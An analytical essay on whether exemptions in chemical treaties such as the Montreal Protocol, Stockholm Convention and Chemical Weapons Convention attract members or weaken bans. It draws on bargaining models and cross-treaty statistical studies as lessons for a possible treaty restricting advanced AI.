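# Whether exemptions for permitted uses widen treaty membership or weaken the ban

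## What exemptions are and how chemical treaties grant them

An exemption allows a named use, user or quantity that a treaty would otherwise ban or limit. Most international bans on dangerous substances contain several. The treaty that ended most production of ozone-destroying chemicals made exemptions for asthma inhalers and the soil fumigant methyl bromide. The mercury treaty controls the use of mercury in small-scale gold mining but does not forbid it, and the ban on chemical weapons permits medical research. Some diplomats and campaigners think exemptions are necessary to get a ban at all, while others think they undermine it. Anyone drafting a treaty to restrict advanced AI would have to choose between these views, and could learn from almost forty years of experience with the chemical treaties.

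### Two claims and what would refute them

The case for exemptions is that they widen membership. Seidel, Huang and Andersen (2016), in *Approaches to Structuring a High Ambient Temperature Exemption*, argue that the parties to the ozone treaty (the states and regional organisations that it binds) felt able to set strict phase-out schedules because they had also provided exemptions for uses with no alternative. This is plausible, but the paper describes how each exemption works and does not identify a government that would have refused the schedule without one. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, makes a related argument about the proposed plastics treaty in a briefing (EIA, 2025), which suggests that rules adjusted to a country's capacity can keep less-prepared states in the treaty without holding back the rest.

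If this membership claim is right, states demanded the exemption, would have stayed out or blocked the restriction without it, and joined once they had it. An exemption granted on those terms is a feasibility bargain. Each of these three parts can turn out to be false. A state may never have asked for the exemption, or may have joined before it existed. It may have joined even though the other parties refused its request, or stayed out even after getting the exemption.

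The case against exemptions concerns what happens after they are granted. In Down To Earth's *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical*, Giulia Carlini, a lawyer at an environmental non-profit, argued in 2025 that adding exemptions to an existing ban put the credibility of the Stockholm Convention in question. The broader worry is that exemptions protect whoever holds them and leave the ban with little effect. This persistence claim predicts that exempted use persists or grows after alternatives exist. Drafters intended exemptions to allow use while nothing can replace the chemical, so the evidence for the claim is use that outlasts a workable substitute. A decline in use once a substitute arrives would count against it.

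The same exemption can both widen membership and weaken the ban. It might persuade a reluctant state to join and then protect that state's industry from the ban for thirty years. Judging whether the treaty gained more from the extra member than it lost on the exempted use requires an estimate of the treaty's depth, meaning how much it changes what its parties do from what they would have done without it.

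### The five regimes

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and similar chemicals. It requires each party to cut production and consumption on a fixed timetable. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reported in November 2026 that the parties had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Developing countries with low consumption, known as Article 5 parties, have later deadlines. They also draw on the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed costs of complying and has US$695 million for 2027–2029. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that replaced CFCs but warm the climate, and it includes an exemption for hot countries. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), 175 of the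 Protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment.

The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that last for years in the environment and build up in animals and people. Governments adopted it on 22 May 2001, according to the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001). The parties add, or "list", chemicals one at a time. They must eliminate chemicals listed in Annex A and restrict those in Annex B, according to a summary by the Pacific environment body SPREP. Either annex can carry exemptions, so the parties argue about exemptions again with each new listing.

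The Minamata Convention, which governments adopted in 2013, places similar controls on mercury. It has 153 parties, according to the open encyclopedia Surf Wiki. It covers mercury mining and trade, the use of mercury in products and factories, and small-scale gold mining (SPREP, 2025). States may register exemptions from the phase-out dates for products and industrial processes. According to the convention's secretariat, these exemptions last five years, and the parties can extend them for up to five more.

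Unlike the other three treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention is a disarmament agreement. It has been in force since 29 April 1997, and Surf Wiki lists only four UN members outside it: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. It was difficult to draft because many chemicals with military uses also have civilian ones. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), states must give up and destroy chemical weapons, and the convention also encourages peaceful chemistry.

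REACH is the European Union's main chemicals law, not a treaty. Member states cannot decline to join it, so it offers no evidence about membership. It is included here for comparison because it puts the burden of proof on the user. Once the EU places a substance on the law's authorisation list, using it is illegal unless someone applies for a specific use and wins approval, according to *Authorisation for the use of substances of concern* on the Luxembourg government's site, Guichet.lu. The rule applies to any quantity.

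### Six forms of exemption

Seidel and colleagues sort the Montreal Protocol's exemptions by timing. Some exempt a whole category of use from the controls at the start, while others come at the end of a phase-out, when the parties review the remaining uses. This section distinguishes six forms of exemption across the Protocol and the other regimes.

The most complete exemption is exclusion by definition. The standard example is feedstock, meaning ozone-depleting chemicals that a factory converts into something else. The 1987 version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1* defined production as the amount made minus the amount destroyed. The version in force also subtracts whatever goes entirely into making other chemicals. A plant can therefore make thousands of tonnes of a banned substance while its government reports zero "production" for the purpose of the limits. Seidel and colleagues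 date this change to 1992, but the chronology in *Ozone Governance and Feedstocks* (Ferris, 2026) lists a decision in 1989 and the amendment in 1990. The 1992 decision dealt with trace residues and leaks. Ferris, a lawyer, also objects to the word "excluded" because states must still report their feedstock use. The objection is legally fair, but it makes no difference to the limits.

A permitted purpose is a use that a treaty allows without an expiry date. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by its oversight body, the OPCW, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. A laboratory with a legitimate research programme therefore cannot keep a stockpile far larger than the research needs. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical attack, military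 uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement. The convention sets out this rule within a definition, so the line between permitted purposes and exclusion by definition is blurry. Unlike the feedstock exclusion, which depends on what happens to the chemical, the weapons ban depends on the holder's intention and the amount held.

The Stockholm Convention usually grants exemptions through time-limited registration. A state enters its name in a public register for a specific exemption, which is a use named in the treaty's annexes. Under Article 4, which appears in the Convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions*, that permission ends five years after the controls on the chemical take effect. A state that wants longer must justify its need in a report, and the parties may then extend the exemption by up to five years at a time. Once no state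 remains on the register for a use, no state can register for it again. Some listings depart from the five-year rule. According to the Convention's *Specific Exemptions* page, certain replacement parts may contain UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight, until the product they repair wears out or until 2044, whichever comes first.

The Montreal Protocol also uses annual approved quantities. Its Article 2A, on the Ozone Secretariat site, sets CFC production at zero except for the amount that the parties judge necessary for essential uses. A state nominates a quantity for a stated application, experts assess the nomination, and the parties decide. Methyl bromide has a parallel procedure for "critical" uses, with different criteria. It also has a second form of exemption, because the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2H* excludes quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation from the count,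 so the parties do not vote on quantities for those uses.

A later deadline temporarily exempts a group of states rather than a particular use. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* lets developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled substances per person delay compliance by ten years. The Kigali Amendment sets three start dates: 2019 for developed countries, 2024 for most developing countries and 2028 for the rest.

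Finally, individual authorisation gives permission to a company rather than a state. The EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, describes two routes under REACH. The authorities must grant the authorisation if the applicant shows adequate control of the risk. Otherwise, they may grant it if the applicant shows that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The legal text in *Granting of authorisations* (2016) requires a holder seeking to keep an authorisation at its review to update the analysis of alternatives and, if a suitable alternative has appeared, to submit a substitution plan with a timetable.

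These forms differ most in who has to act for the exempted use to continue. Feedstock producers don't have to do anything, while their critics must persuade the parties to change the rules. A state on the Stockholm register loses its exemption if it does nothing.

### The missing counterfactual

Whether exemptions widen membership or weaken the ban depends on what would have happened under the same treaty without them, which nobody can observe. The Montreal Protocol had exemptions and practically every state joined. This is consistent with the claim that exemptions widen membership, but those states might have joined anyway.

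A government that wants an exemption has good reason to threaten to stay out of the treaty whether or not it means it, so the threat is weak evidence that it would stay out. States also tend to request exemptions for uses that are hard to replace. Those uses would probably last longer than others under any rules, so their survival alone does not show that the exemption prolonged them.

The documents don't settle whether governments needed the feedstock exclusion to adopt the Protocol. They adopted it in 1987 without the exclusion in its text, which suggests they did not. But Ferris quotes a negotiating report from May 1987 which already noted that some of these chemicals serve as intermediates and do not all reach the atmosphere, so industrial states may have signed expecting the correction that came two years later.

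An exemption's environmental effect is easier to estimate than its effect on membership, because a scientist can change one number in a model and hold the others constant. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) does this for feedstock. The parties had excluded feedstock because they assumed that plants leaked about 0.5% of what they produced and that use would decline. But reported use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and typical leakage is now estimated at 3.6%. The paper projects that if leakage continues at current rates from 2024, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere will fall back to their 1980 level in 2073, compared with 2066 at 0.5% leakage and 2065 with no leakage.

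This is strong evidence that an exemption outgrew the assumptions behind it, but weaker evidence for the persistence claim. The delay from 2066 to 2073 comes entirely from leaks above the assumed rate. If plants leaked as little as the parties once believed, feedstock use would delay recovery by only about a year, from 2065 to 2066. The scenarios vary the leakage, so they don't show whether manufacturers could do without these feedstocks. Some of the growth in feedstock use comes from carbon tetrachloride, one of the banned chemicals, which is used to make newer refrigerants that replace HFCs.

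Some parties have since come to defend the feedstock exclusion, which once looked harmless. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/5*, the parties noted "significant increases" in feedstock production but only requested and encouraged efforts to cut emissions. EIA reports that when some parties proposed a further decision in late 2025, India and Saudi Arabia led the opposition.

No exercise like the three-scenario one exists for treaty membership. The Ozone Secretariat projects that without the Kigali Amendment, annual HFC emissions would rise from 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. But this projection removes the whole amendment, so it doesn't show which countries would have refused an amendment with a single deadline and no exemptions. The closest thing to an experiment is a case where one exemption changed while the rest of the treaty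 stayed the same, for instance because the exemption expired or the parties approved less than a state had requested. Other kinds of evidence each provide part of the comparison between a treaty with exemptions and one without.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining models | When a state would gain by holding out for an exemption | Whether real governments were in that position |
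| Statistical studies across treaties | Whether more flexible treaties have more members | Whether flexibility was the cause, since negotiators choose it with membership in mind |
| Negotiating records | Who asked for an exemption, and what they threatened | Whether they meant it |
| Treaty texts and ratification debates | What governments and legislators said they needed | How they would have voted without it |
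| State choices | Which eligible states took up an exemption | What the option was worth to states that never used it |
| Annual quantity records | Whether exempted use fell as alternatives arrived | Who would have stayed out |
| Exemption registers | Whether states renewed their exemptions or let them lapse | Whether use stopped on the ground |
| Application files | What users offered as proof, and how regulators responded | How many users switched without ever applying |
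| Field measurement | Actual use or pollution, including what nobody reported | What the level would have been without the treaty |
| Inventories of equipment and stockpiles | Whether an exempted use became costlier to end, a condition called lock-in | Whether owners would have made the same investments anyway |

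## What bargaining models predict about exemptions

Researchers use bargaining models to work out which treaty governments would sign, given a few assumptions about what those governments want and can do. The models show what would have to be true for an exemption to be worth granting.

### Ten states and one chemical

Suppose ten states each use 100 units of a dangerous chemical a year, and four of them each need 20 of those units for something no other chemical can do. Under a strict ban, six states join and stop using the chemical, while the other four stay out and keep using 100 units each, so 400 of the original 1,000 units remain. If the ban exempts the irreplaceable use, all ten states join and only 80 units remain.

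On these numbers, the exemption is worth granting even if the four are probably bluffing. If all four would stay out of a strict ban with probability p, and would otherwise all join, the strict ban leaves 400p units on average. That is more than the 80 left under the exemption whenever p is above 20%. This threshold equals the exempted share of each holdout's use, so a broader exemption is justified only by a more believable threat to stay out.

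The exemption looks worse when states that could manage without the chemical claim it too. If all ten keep 20 units, 200 remain, which is still better than 400. But if the exempted share rises to 40%, each state keeps 40 units and the total is back at 400.

### Treaties that everyone obeys

States mostly comply with their treaties, although other states rarely punish them for violations. By the early 1990s some scholars had concluded that punishment matters little and that treaties mainly need good management. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones that require little of them. Downs and his coauthors compared these governments to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays only easy pieces.

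The model has two states with tariffs of 100%. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by keeping its own tariff while the other cut. To deter cheating, each state threatens to abandon the agreement for a set number of periods if the other cheats. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so a deeper treaty needs a longer punishment. In a numerical example, two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut, while even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19%. These figures depend on the chosen payoffs and an interest rate of 5%, so only the pattern applies to other treaties. The model also assumes that each state notices when the other cheats.

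An exemption reduces the temptation to cheat by permitting the use a state would most want to continue. That could keep a weakly enforced treaty from collapsing. It also makes a good compliance record poor evidence of depth, since a state can comply fully by giving up only what it would have given up anyway. Suppose each of the four reluctant states had already planned to replace 80 of its 100 units because the substitutes were cheaper. The strict ban would then also leave 80 units in use, and the exemption would add four members without removing any units.

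Downs and colleagues thought the Montreal Protocol was a shallow treaty of this sort. They cited economists who believed it mostly wrote down cuts that polluters were already willing to make, and they noted that most of the fall in CFC emissions came before ratification. This may be fair for the treaty's first years. But they were writing in 1996, before developing countries had reached their later deadlines, so their judgement doesn't cover much of the phase-out. Their clearer example is the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement on marine pollution. Governments reached consensus by dropping every meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased.

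One remedy would be to exclude the states that would break the rules most often, so that the rest could set stricter rules. Downs and colleagues raised this possibility but said they did not know whether governments have to choose between a strict treaty and a large membership.

### Different duties for different members

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that a large membership often doesn't dilute a treaty. He was challenging a model in which members vote on one limit that applies to all of them. If eleven states, ranked from the keenest to the most reluctant, all join, a majority vote produces the limit that the sixth state prefers. If only the five keenest join, the vote produces the third state's preferred limit, which is stricter. A large membership does dilute the treaty in this model, but only because everyone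 has to accept the same limit.

Gilligan's own model lets the limits differ between states. Each state wants to pollute a certain amount itself and wants the others not to pollute at all. A randomly chosen state proposes which states to invite and a pollution limit for each. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round and bargaining starts again. Once all the invited states accept, if one violates the treaty, all the members return to their old pollution levels for a while.

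In one of his examples, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth, reluctant state would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five allows the reluctant state 1.34 units and lowers the total to 2.182. If the treaty covers only the other four, the total is 3.465. Part of the difference comes from those four, which together emit about 0.84 units when the fifth state is included and 1.465 when it is left out. They emit less when it is included because even a small cut by the reluctant state makes the treaty more valuable to them, so the proposer can ask more of them before they would refuse.

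This matters for exemptions because a complete ban sets the same limit, zero, for every state. Gilligan cites the Montreal Protocol as a treaty that allowed each state a different level. That was true while states were cutting by percentages, but not once they have to phase a chemical out entirely. An exemption lets the limits differ again, provided that it goes only to the states that need it. If every member can claim it, they all get the same looser limit, and a large membership dilutes the treaty after all.

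The model leaves out the best reason to stay out of a treaty, which is to benefit from other states' efforts without contributing. Gilligan's reluctant state would be better off outside while the other four cut their pollution. It joins only because the rules require unanimity, so its refusal would leave everyone without a treaty. Gilligan admits that real treaties take effect without every relevant state. An exemption alone might therefore fail to bring in a holdout, and the members might also have to offer it money or restrict trade with outsiders.

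Gilligan's model also assumes that outsiders don't pollute more when members pollute less, which makes exemptions look worse compared with a strict ban. If the four outsiders in the ten-state example took over production that the six members had given up, the strict ban would leave more than 400 units.

Fitting duties to each state also takes work. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, modelled the choice between a single agreement, which wastes incentives by offering every state the same ones however hard it finds compliance, and tailored agreements, which waste effort on extra negotiation. An exemption clause in a single treaty is a compromise between the two, but it requires some way to distinguish states that depend on a use from states that would merely like to keep it. Gilligan avoids this problem by assuming that the proposer already knows what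 each state wants.

### Making an exemption cost something

Imposing a penalty for using an exemption is one way to separate governments that need it from those that don't. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) studied escape clauses, which let a government temporarily suspend a trade commitment without leaving the agreement. Their model has two identical countries that trade one good. In each period, a shock changes how hard domestic firms press for protection, and each government knows how much pressure it faces but not how much the other does. Each government can comply, break the agreement, or use the escape clause and pay a penalty.

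A government's choice depends on how much it would gain from protecting its firms in a given period. If the gain is smaller than the penalty, the government complies. If the gain is larger, it pays the penalty, protects its firms and then returns to the agreement. But if both the gain and the penalty exceed the most it will pay to stay in, it quits for good. A penalty that is too low therefore leads to constant escapes, while one that is too high makes the agreement break under a severe shock. The two governments settle on a penalty between these extremes before the agreement starts. Nobody has to force them to pay it, because a government that wants the other to keep cooperating has a reason to pay in public.

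The same reasoning suggests that charging for an exemption could limit how many of the ten states claim it. Suppose that replacing 20 units would cost six of the states $5 million a year each and the other four $50 million each. If the exemption is free, all ten claim it and 200 units remain. If it costs $10 million a year, the six find it cheaper to switch, the four still join and claim it, and 80 units remain. If it costs $60 million, nobody claims it, the four stay out of the treaty, and the total is 400 units again.

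In Rosendorff and Milner's model of trade escapes, governments return to compliance because the pressure on them passes. But a state whose farmers have no alternative to a banned fumigant will still need an exemption next year. The penalty for using the exemption gives the state a reason to look for a substitute, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will find one.

A treaty can require states to prove that they need an exemption instead of charging them for it. Under GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate its trading partners or face retaliation. According to research by Pelc that Helfer describes in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, governments invoked the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but compensation and retaliation almost disappeared. Instead, a government had to prove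 that its situation met set criteria, and other governments could challenge the proof. Like a payment, this requirement can discourage states that don't need the exemption, since a state with no alternative should find it easier to prove its case. But somebody competent has to check the proof. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, assume that only the government itself knows how much pressure it faces, which would make checking difficult.

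### Flexibility as insurance

Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because a government worries less about the initial terms if it can deviate later. Helfer compares such terms to an insurance policy. A government that doesn't know how burdensome a treaty will be is more willing to join if it can adjust its commitments when things go badly. On this view, an exemption can attract states that never use it. For example, a government may sign because the exemption would protect it if one of its industries found no substitute for what the treaty bans.

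Like insurance, an exemption also changes how governments behave once they have it. Helfer warns that if an exemption is easy to use, governments will use it when compliance is merely inconvenient. Others will expect this and put less effort into complying themselves. If an exemption is too hard to use, some states will refuse to join and others will break the rules.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) applies the insurance idea to fixed-term treaties. Its model assumes that states dislike risk and can't foresee how circumstances will change. It predicts that they will choose a fixed term more often when uncertainty or their dislike of risk is greater, and less often when a fixed term is more burdensome. Koremenos tested these predictions on a random sample of agreements. In her earlier *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), states don't know how a treaty will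 divide the gains, so they sign for a limited time, learn who benefits and renegotiate. This works less well when outside events obscure the treaty's effects.

Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was originally limited to 25 years. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, the United States' European allies demanded the limit because they worried about the treaty's effects on their security and economies.

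An expiry date on an exemption has the opposite effect from an expiry date on a treaty, because it reduces the holder's freedom instead of restoring it. A nervous government should therefore value a temporary exemption less than a permanent one, and could stay out of the treaty if the exemption would expire too soon.

### Adding time

Over 30 years, a permanent exemption for the four states leaves 80 units a year, or 2,400 in total. A strict ban leaves 400 units a year until the four join, which adds up to 2,400 after six years, so the strict ban does better if they would join sooner than that. If the exemption ends after ten years, it leaves 800 units in total, and the four would have to join within two years for the strict ban to do better.

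| Arrangement | Use over 30 years (unit-years) | The strict ban does better if the holdouts would join within |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for four states, ending after 10 years | 800 | 2 years |
| The same exemption, extended once to 20 years | 1,600 | 4 years |
| Permanent exemption for four states | 2,400 | 6 years |
| Permanent exemption, with all ten states keeping 20 units | 6,000 | 15 years |
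| Permanent exemption, with all ten states keeping 40 units | 12,000 | 30 years |

Late joining is at least possible in theory. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a treaty that protects a shared good such as the climate, and finds that membership can start small and grow large. But the comparison also depends on why the holdouts join. Each figure in the table is based on the assumption that they give up the chemical entirely when they join, including for the use they couldn't replace before.

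If the four states join the strict treaty because a substitute has been invented, exempted users could adopt it in the same year. With a substitute in year six, the strict ban would leave 2,400 unit-years and the exemption only 480. The strict ban would leave fewer only if the four states' exempted use lasted more than five times as long as their absence from the strict treaty. This could happen if staying outside the treaty is uncomfortable enough to make them join sooner, or if exempted users ignore a substitute that works. Otherwise, the exemption would leave far fewer unit-years.

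### Whether anyone believes the expiry date

An expiry date helps only if the exemption ends. Suppose that in year ten the four states still depend on the chemical and threaten to leave. The other parties face the same choice as at the start, between 80 units and 400, so they have the same reason to give in. A firm that expects them to give in has little reason to pay for a substitute, so it can truthfully say it isn't ready when the expiry date arrives.

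Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, give a general model of why policies persist. People who benefit from a policy take steps that make it worth more to them later, so they become willing to pay more to keep it. For instance, a company that buys machinery for an exempted process then has more to lose if the exemption ends, so it will lobby harder to keep it. Coate and Morris show that politics can then produce a series of policies that leaves some people worse off, and nobody better off, than another available series would have. *Policy Persistence and Rent Extraction* (2013) describes a similar pattern, in which a government backs a project for its real economic benefits and keeps backing it after those have run out, which profits the lobby.

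Firms may invest in order to influence the decision. *Time Consistency and Investment Incentives in Environmental Policy* (Dijkstra, 2002) models a polluting firm that can expand its capacity. The more the firm has invested, the more output the regulator has reason to allow. If the regulator can't commit to a limit in advance, the firm builds too much. Periodic reviews of an exemption carry the same risk if the reviewers treat existing capacity as evidence of need.

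Matsuyama (1990), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Trade Liberalization Game*, asked whether a government can make a protected firm invest by threatening to remove its protection. In one outcome of the model the threat works perfectly, but if the firm hasn't invested by the deadline, both sides may prefer to agree on more time. Matsuyama found that the threat is not "renegotiation-proof", meaning that it does not survive this temptation to extend the deadline.

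Some models have more hopeful results. Miravete, in *Time-Consistent Protection with Learning by Doing*, found that a government can overcome its lack of commitment if firms' costs fall as they gain experience. With an exemption, this helps if firms are gaining experience with a substitute, because that makes it easier to switch. More experience with the banned chemical makes switching harder.

The threat to leave may also weaken over time. By year ten the four states have replaced 80 of their 100 units. If switching back would be expensive, leaving the treaty would let them keep only the 20 units still in use. Refusing an extension would then leave at most 80 units in use, no more than granting it would. The parties could therefore refuse, and firms that understood this would have a reason to prepare.

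Matsuyama and Dijkstra each assume one government facing one firm, which is simpler than a treaty. Under the Stockholm Convention, for instance, a state that wants more time has to both satisfy its own industry and persuade other governments.

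## Statistical studies of flexibility and membership across treaties

If exemptions widen membership, treaties that have them should attract more states than similar treaties that don't. Researchers can make such comparisons because they have coded the clauses of hundreds of treaties. But negotiators tend to add flexibility where they expect states to be reluctant to join, so flexible and strict treaties differ before anyone signs them. This selection problem can make exemptions appear to reduce membership even when they increase it.

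Suppose that ten treaties cover easy subjects and ten cover hard ones. On an easy subject, a strict treaty attracts 150 members and a treaty with exemptions attracts 160. On a hard subject, the figures are 60 and 90. Exemptions therefore raise membership on both kinds of subject. But negotiators include them in only two of the easy treaties and in eight of the hard ones. The treaties with exemptions then average 104 members, while those without average 132. Anyone who compared only the averages would conclude that exemptions reduce a treaty's membership by 28.

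The bias can also go the other way. Negotiators who badly want every state to join may offer both exemptions and money, and a study may then credit the exemptions with members the money attracted. Controlling for a treaty's subject helps only if the subject reflects how reluctant states were to join. Researchers also can't observe treaties that never came into existence. If a state would have blocked a treaty without an exemption, the strict version of that treaty is missing from the data, so the comparison leaves out the exemption's largest possible benefit, making the treaty possible at all.

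### Ratifications of environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) ran the broadest test of whether demanding treaties deter states from joining, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* They counted how many states had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties by 2006 and recorded each treaty's features. They then used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts, to estimate how ratifications varied with each feature, holding the others constant. They also adjusted for older treaties having had more time to gain members.

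| Treaty feature | Estimated difference in ratifications | Statistically significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific quantitative targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries only | +648% | Yes |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |
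| Protection of a global public good | −45% | Yes |

The result for targets bears most directly on exemptions, because an exemption softens a target. The standard error implies a 95% range from about 4% to 49% fewer ratifications. On the central estimate, an exemption that removed a target's whole deterrent effect would raise ratifications by about 43%, for example from 70 to 100. But Bernauer and colleagues suspect that they underestimated the deterrent effect, since negotiators may already have weakened the targets to attract members. Their coding can't show whether exemptions weakened the targets, because they counted a treaty with a numerical target as having one however many uses it exempted.

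They offered two replies to the selection problem. They argued that if bargaining had already fitted every treaty to what states wanted, ratifications should vary little between treaties, but the number ranged from 1 to 180. They also repeated the analysis for groups of countries divided by income, population and political system, and the main results held. Neither reply is very convincing. Ratifications could still vary if negotiators tried to accommodate reluctant states and only partly succeeded, and the results could hold across groups if a hard subject put off rich and poor countries alike.

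A fuller correction would require an "instrument" for each treaty feature, meaning something that affects whether negotiators include the feature but has no other connection to membership. Bernauer and colleagues needed eight, which seemed to them impossible to find. They also acknowledged that the hardest problems may never reach ratification.

The small effect of stricter rules is consistent with other research. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, which studies the world trade system, reports that the few comparisons across treaties give little support to the idea that larger agreements require less of their members. The paper connects this finding to Gilligan's model, in which limits can differ between states. The connection is plausible, but Bernauer and colleagues did not record whether limits differed in this way, so their results don't test Gilligan's explanation.

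Bernauer and colleagues also wrote that several authors had shown that treaties with flexibility provisions and escape clauses have more ratifications, but some of the works they cited don't show this. Rosendorff and Milner's work was a mathematical model, and Koremenos's 2005 study did not test how many states joined the treaties in its sample.

### Escape clauses in trade

In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), Kucik and Reinhardt studied anti-dumping rules, which let a government tax imports sold at unfairly low prices. The trade rules offer this option to all members, but a state can use it only if it has a domestic anti-dumping system. Kucik and Reinhardt could therefore compare states that faced the same treaty text but differed in their ability to use its main flexibility provision.

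States with an anti-dumping system were significantly more likely to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). They also accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. Causation could run the other way, since a government might set up the system because it is about to join. Kucik and Reinhardt found that states joining the WTO were more likely to adopt anti-dumping systems, but having a system was still associated with joining after their statistical model allowed for this.

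The best statistical evidence that flexibility widens membership comes from the WTO, a setting that favours the claim. A state outside the WTO does not get the market access that members give each other, so it has a strong reason to join if the terms are acceptable. Protecting the ozone layer, by contrast, benefits even states outside the Montreal Protocol. The 45% shortfall in ratifications for treaties on global public goods suggests that this difference matters.

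Trade researchers have also asked whether deeper agreements are more flexible. In *The politics of trade agreement design*, Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015) coded 587 trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. They measured depth by counting up to 48 provisions on matters such as services, investment and competition, and flexibility by counting four escape clauses, including anti-dumping duties and general safeguards for firms harmed by imports. In an ordered probit model, which is used for outcomes in ranked categories, moving from the shallowest agreement to the deepest raised the probability of having all four escape clauses by 63 percentage points, with a 95% range of 52 to 71.

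Two processes could produce this pattern. Governments may accept deep commitments only because they can suspend them under pressure, which is close to a feasibility bargain. Alternatively, a deep agreement may threaten more domestic firms, which then lobby for protection. In that case, the exemption would serve the firms but would not have made the agreement possible. Baccini and colleagues did not test which came first, but they thought that negotiators of these agreements usually settle the depth before the flexibility. This order fits the lobbying explanation somewhat better, although governments could also agree to a deep treaty because they expect escape clauses later.

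The outcome variable in this study is the content of an agreement, and the number of members is only a control variable. Membership has almost no relationship with flexibility once the other variables are held constant. This is weak evidence against the claim that flexibility widens membership, because 358 of the 587 agreements are bilateral and their negotiators had fixed the membership at two from the start.

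A treaty with escape clauses is not necessarily demanding. In shallow agreements, democracies had an average of 2.88 of the four clauses and non-democracies had 1.95. In deep agreements, the averages were 3.57 and 3.64. To explain the difference, Baccini and colleagues argue that voters notice high tariffs, so democratic governments prefer to protect their industries with less visible measures and want permission to use them even in an agreement that requires little. Similarly, an industry might obtain an exemption from a weak chemical treaty that would hardly have affected it.

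Governments also restrict the escape clauses they grant. Baccini and colleagues counted six restrictions, one of which confines safeguards to the transition period. Agreements with all four escape clauses were 83 percentage points more likely to have at least one restriction than agreements with no escape clauses. This is partly because an agreement with more escape clauses has more to restrict, but the relationship also held among agreements that had at least one escape clause.

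Negotiators have good reason to impose such limits. In a book on trade escape clauses, Pelc found that countries use flexibility more often once they make more ambitious commitments, and that unconstrained flexibility makes trade less predictable, which acts like a significant tax on it. A deep agreement with many escape clauses may therefore achieve less than its members promised. These findings support part of the case against exemptions, though they don't show that exempted users ignore available substitutes.

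Some of the trade evidence applies to chemical treaties better than the rest. Anti-dumping duties differ from use exemptions because they respond to particular imports rather than a continuing need. Phase-in periods for tariff cuts more closely resemble the later deadlines that chemical treaties give some states. Baccini and colleagues found that the deepest agreements allowed about eight more years for these cuts than the shallowest. This suggests that negotiators pair demanding commitments with extra time, but not that the extra time persuaded any state to join.

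### Exit clauses, reservations and exceptions

Withdrawal clauses provide a more direct test of membership, although they let a state leave the whole treaty rather than continue one use. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, used data on 619 environmental agreements, mainly from 2004 to 2014, and found that states were more likely to sign agreements requiring a relatively long notice period before withdrawal, though few agreements did. Long notice makes a treaty less flexible, but it could still attract members because it gives each state some protection against others leaving suddenly.

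With use exemptions too, a government may like its own exemption and dislike everyone else's, so the overall effect on membership could go either way. This is one reason not to treat all flexibility as a single quantity. Another is that negotiators choose each kind of provision for its own purpose, as Koremenos and Nau concluded in 2010 work that Peacock and colleagues cite. In their sample of 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental, longer notice periods were more common where states had stronger incentives to cheat. Like the 2005 study, this work explains treaty design, not membership.

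In a network analysis of states' signatures over time, Peacock and colleagues also found that a state was more likely to sign an agreement if it had previously signed others with the same type of withdrawal clause. The choice of clause for a given treaty can't explain this result on its own, because states differ in their past experience. But a government with a lasting preference for one type of clause would also sign such treaties repeatedly, whether or not familiarity influenced it.

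Reservations, which let a state exclude a provision for itself when it joins, are closer to exemptions because the state remains a member. But a state makes its own reservation, while the other parties usually have to write a use exemption into the treaty or approve it. According to Université Laval's *Other codings of IEA design features*, a list of treaty datasets, 368 of 517 coded environmental agreements don't mention reservations, 81 forbid them and 68 expressly allow at least some.

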